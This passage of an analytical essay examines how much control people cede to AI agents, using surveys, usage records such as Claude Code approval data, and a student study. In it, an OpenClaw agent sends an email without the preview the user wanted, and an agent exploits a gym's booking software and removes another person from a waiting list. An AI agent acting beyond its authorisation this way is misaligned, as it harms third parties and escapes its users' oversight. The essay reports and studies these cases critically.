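The 86% probably doesn't apply directly to everyday work. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had two years or less of analysis experience. The experiment also had no comparison group that heard the same one-sided case from a human colleague, so it can't show that people defer to AI in particular. But an agent without these instructions isn't neutral. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so teams that rely on the same model may reach similar conclusions without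 realising why.

Following the agent may still have been a good choice. Of another 11 analysts who worked without AI, six made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

### Records of what people delegate

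Records of ordinary use show which tasks people choose to hand over. The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can operate websites for the user. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet between July and October 2025. The researchers counted an interaction as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, which excluded ordinary searches. Of the agentic requests, 55% were for personal use, 30% for work and 16% for education. People used the agent for mundane tasks such as editing documents, looking for products and managing account settings.

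Comet was new, so its users were early adopters. The percentages are shares of requests, so people who made more requests count for more, which gives enthusiasts even more weight. Mundane tasks in one browser also don't mean that people keep AI away from important work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot and coding agent. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them.

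Unlike those two studies, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how closely people supervised Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

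Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, this is a move from approving the computer's suggestions towards letting it act unless someone stops it. The explanation fits both trends, but an interruption isn't always an override. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 31% happened because the agent was too slow or doing too much, or because users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

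The rise from 20% to 40% may also partly reflect who kept using the product, so it is unclear how much individual users changed. Anthropic drew these figures from people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These are very heavy users, and people who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped long before.

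Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Records like these mostly show what people let agents do when they can undo the result, so they are poor evidence about actions that are harder to reverse, such as closing a valve that takes a day to reopen.

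### What developers say

Developers' own answers sound more cautious. Meyers reports that in a May 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals used agents, nearly double the share a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents operate entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to the system. In the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, which had 1,053 responses, 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy to do so. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, describe professionals in much the same way. ("Vibe coding" is slang for accepting an AI's code without much review.)

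The 63% and Claude Code's records could both be accurate, because the survey counts people and the records count sessions. The contrast between them doesn't necessarily mean that developers are more trusting than they admit. If 63 of 100 developers never used autopilot and ran one session a day, while the other 37 each ran four, including two on autopilot, then 74 of the 211 daily sessions, or 35%, would run without approvals.

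Autopilot may also mean different things in the two sources. A developer who approves everything automatically but watches the screen, ready to interrupt, might say in a survey that the agent never runs entirely on autopilot. And the survey respondents used many different agents, while the records cover only one. To find out whether developers describe their own behaviour accurately, a researcher would have to ask the survey question of people whose sessions are on record and compare each answer with what the person did.

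### Students and an email

*Assistant or Actor?*, a study of 20 computer science students, covers what people wanted beforehand and how they felt after an agent had acted. In an initial survey of 64 students, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% wanted full delegation. The 20 participants came from this group, and 15 of them were worried about security and unintended actions before they began.

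Each participant then used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. These are their average ratings on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
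| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The researchers call this delegation regret, which is unhappiness that an agent did something the person would not have authorised, even if it did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

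The submission check had the highest stakes, but students felt the least need for the agent to ask first, probably because the agent only told them which file to submit. An email, by contrast, goes to someone else and can't be recalled. The study can't show which of these differences mattered, but a factorial survey could.

Regret about the email may also have come partly from its quality, because that task had the lowest success rating. Students hadn't chosen to let the agent send it, since the written scenario told them to, and the agent used a test account, so a bad email would have done them little harm. They rated their wish for approval after each task, and it may have been weaker beforehand. Afterwards, nobody ruled out using the agent. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, seven would use it for many everyday tasks, and 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

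### Use without willingness

A usage record of the email task would show 20 people asking an agent to send an email and 20 emails sent. They would look completely willing to cede control, although nearly all of the students wanted a preview.

Default settings also make usage harder to interpret. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the setting, so some people who approve each action may never have looked for an alternative. In Bambauer and Risch's scenarios, changing only which decision-maker was already in place produced a 20-point difference. Switching to automatic approval takes a deliberate step, so it is better evidence of willingness than most usage data. Defaults can also make people look more willing than they are. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that people may come to use agents gradually as companies add them to familiar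 products. Someone whose office software starts handling a task by itself hasn't necessarily decided to delegate it.

Anthropic acknowledges in a page on trustworthy agents that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Suppose a developer approves 100 actions and would object to five of them if she read them. If she reads one request in ten, she will catch 0.5 of the five on average, so the record will usually show 99 or 100 approvals. A developer who read everything and agreed with all of it could leave the same record. Among agents built by companies other than Anthropic, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Surveys would suggest more supervision of difficult work, but approving every step is much less practical when there are hundreds of them.

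Usage records don't show which tasks people considered delegating but decided not to. If 900 of 1,000 users ask an agent to look for products and 20 ask it to pay a bill, the other 980 may not trust it with money, may have no bills to pay that week, or may never have thought to ask. A survey can distinguish these cases by asking about bills directly, but Comet's records can't.

The records show what people asked for more clearly than how much control they meant to hand over. The Indian Express describes an Australian who asked an OpenClaw agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed another person from the list. The man had asked for help getting a place, but he hadn't authorised the agent to use whatever methods it could find.

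People may also keep using an agent because they can't tell how well it serves them. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 Anthropic had agents buy and sell goods for 69 of its employees for a week, with a budget of $100 each. The agents interviewed the employees beforehand but could not consult them while bargaining. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't realise they were losing out. If those people signed up again, it would show that they were willing to delegate, but not that they would still be willing if they knew they were losing out.

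Frequent use of agents doesn't prove that cautious survey answers are insincere. A developer who says that agents shouldn't make unapproved changes may mean it, and still click through the approval requests because there are 60 of them and it is late. Her behaviour shows how much control she exercises with the tool she has, which may be less than she wants. Claude Code now has a mode that shows users a plan of the whole task, which they can edit and approve before anything happens. If people who used to click through the requests start rejecting or editing plans, their earlier approvals weren't evidence that they agreed.
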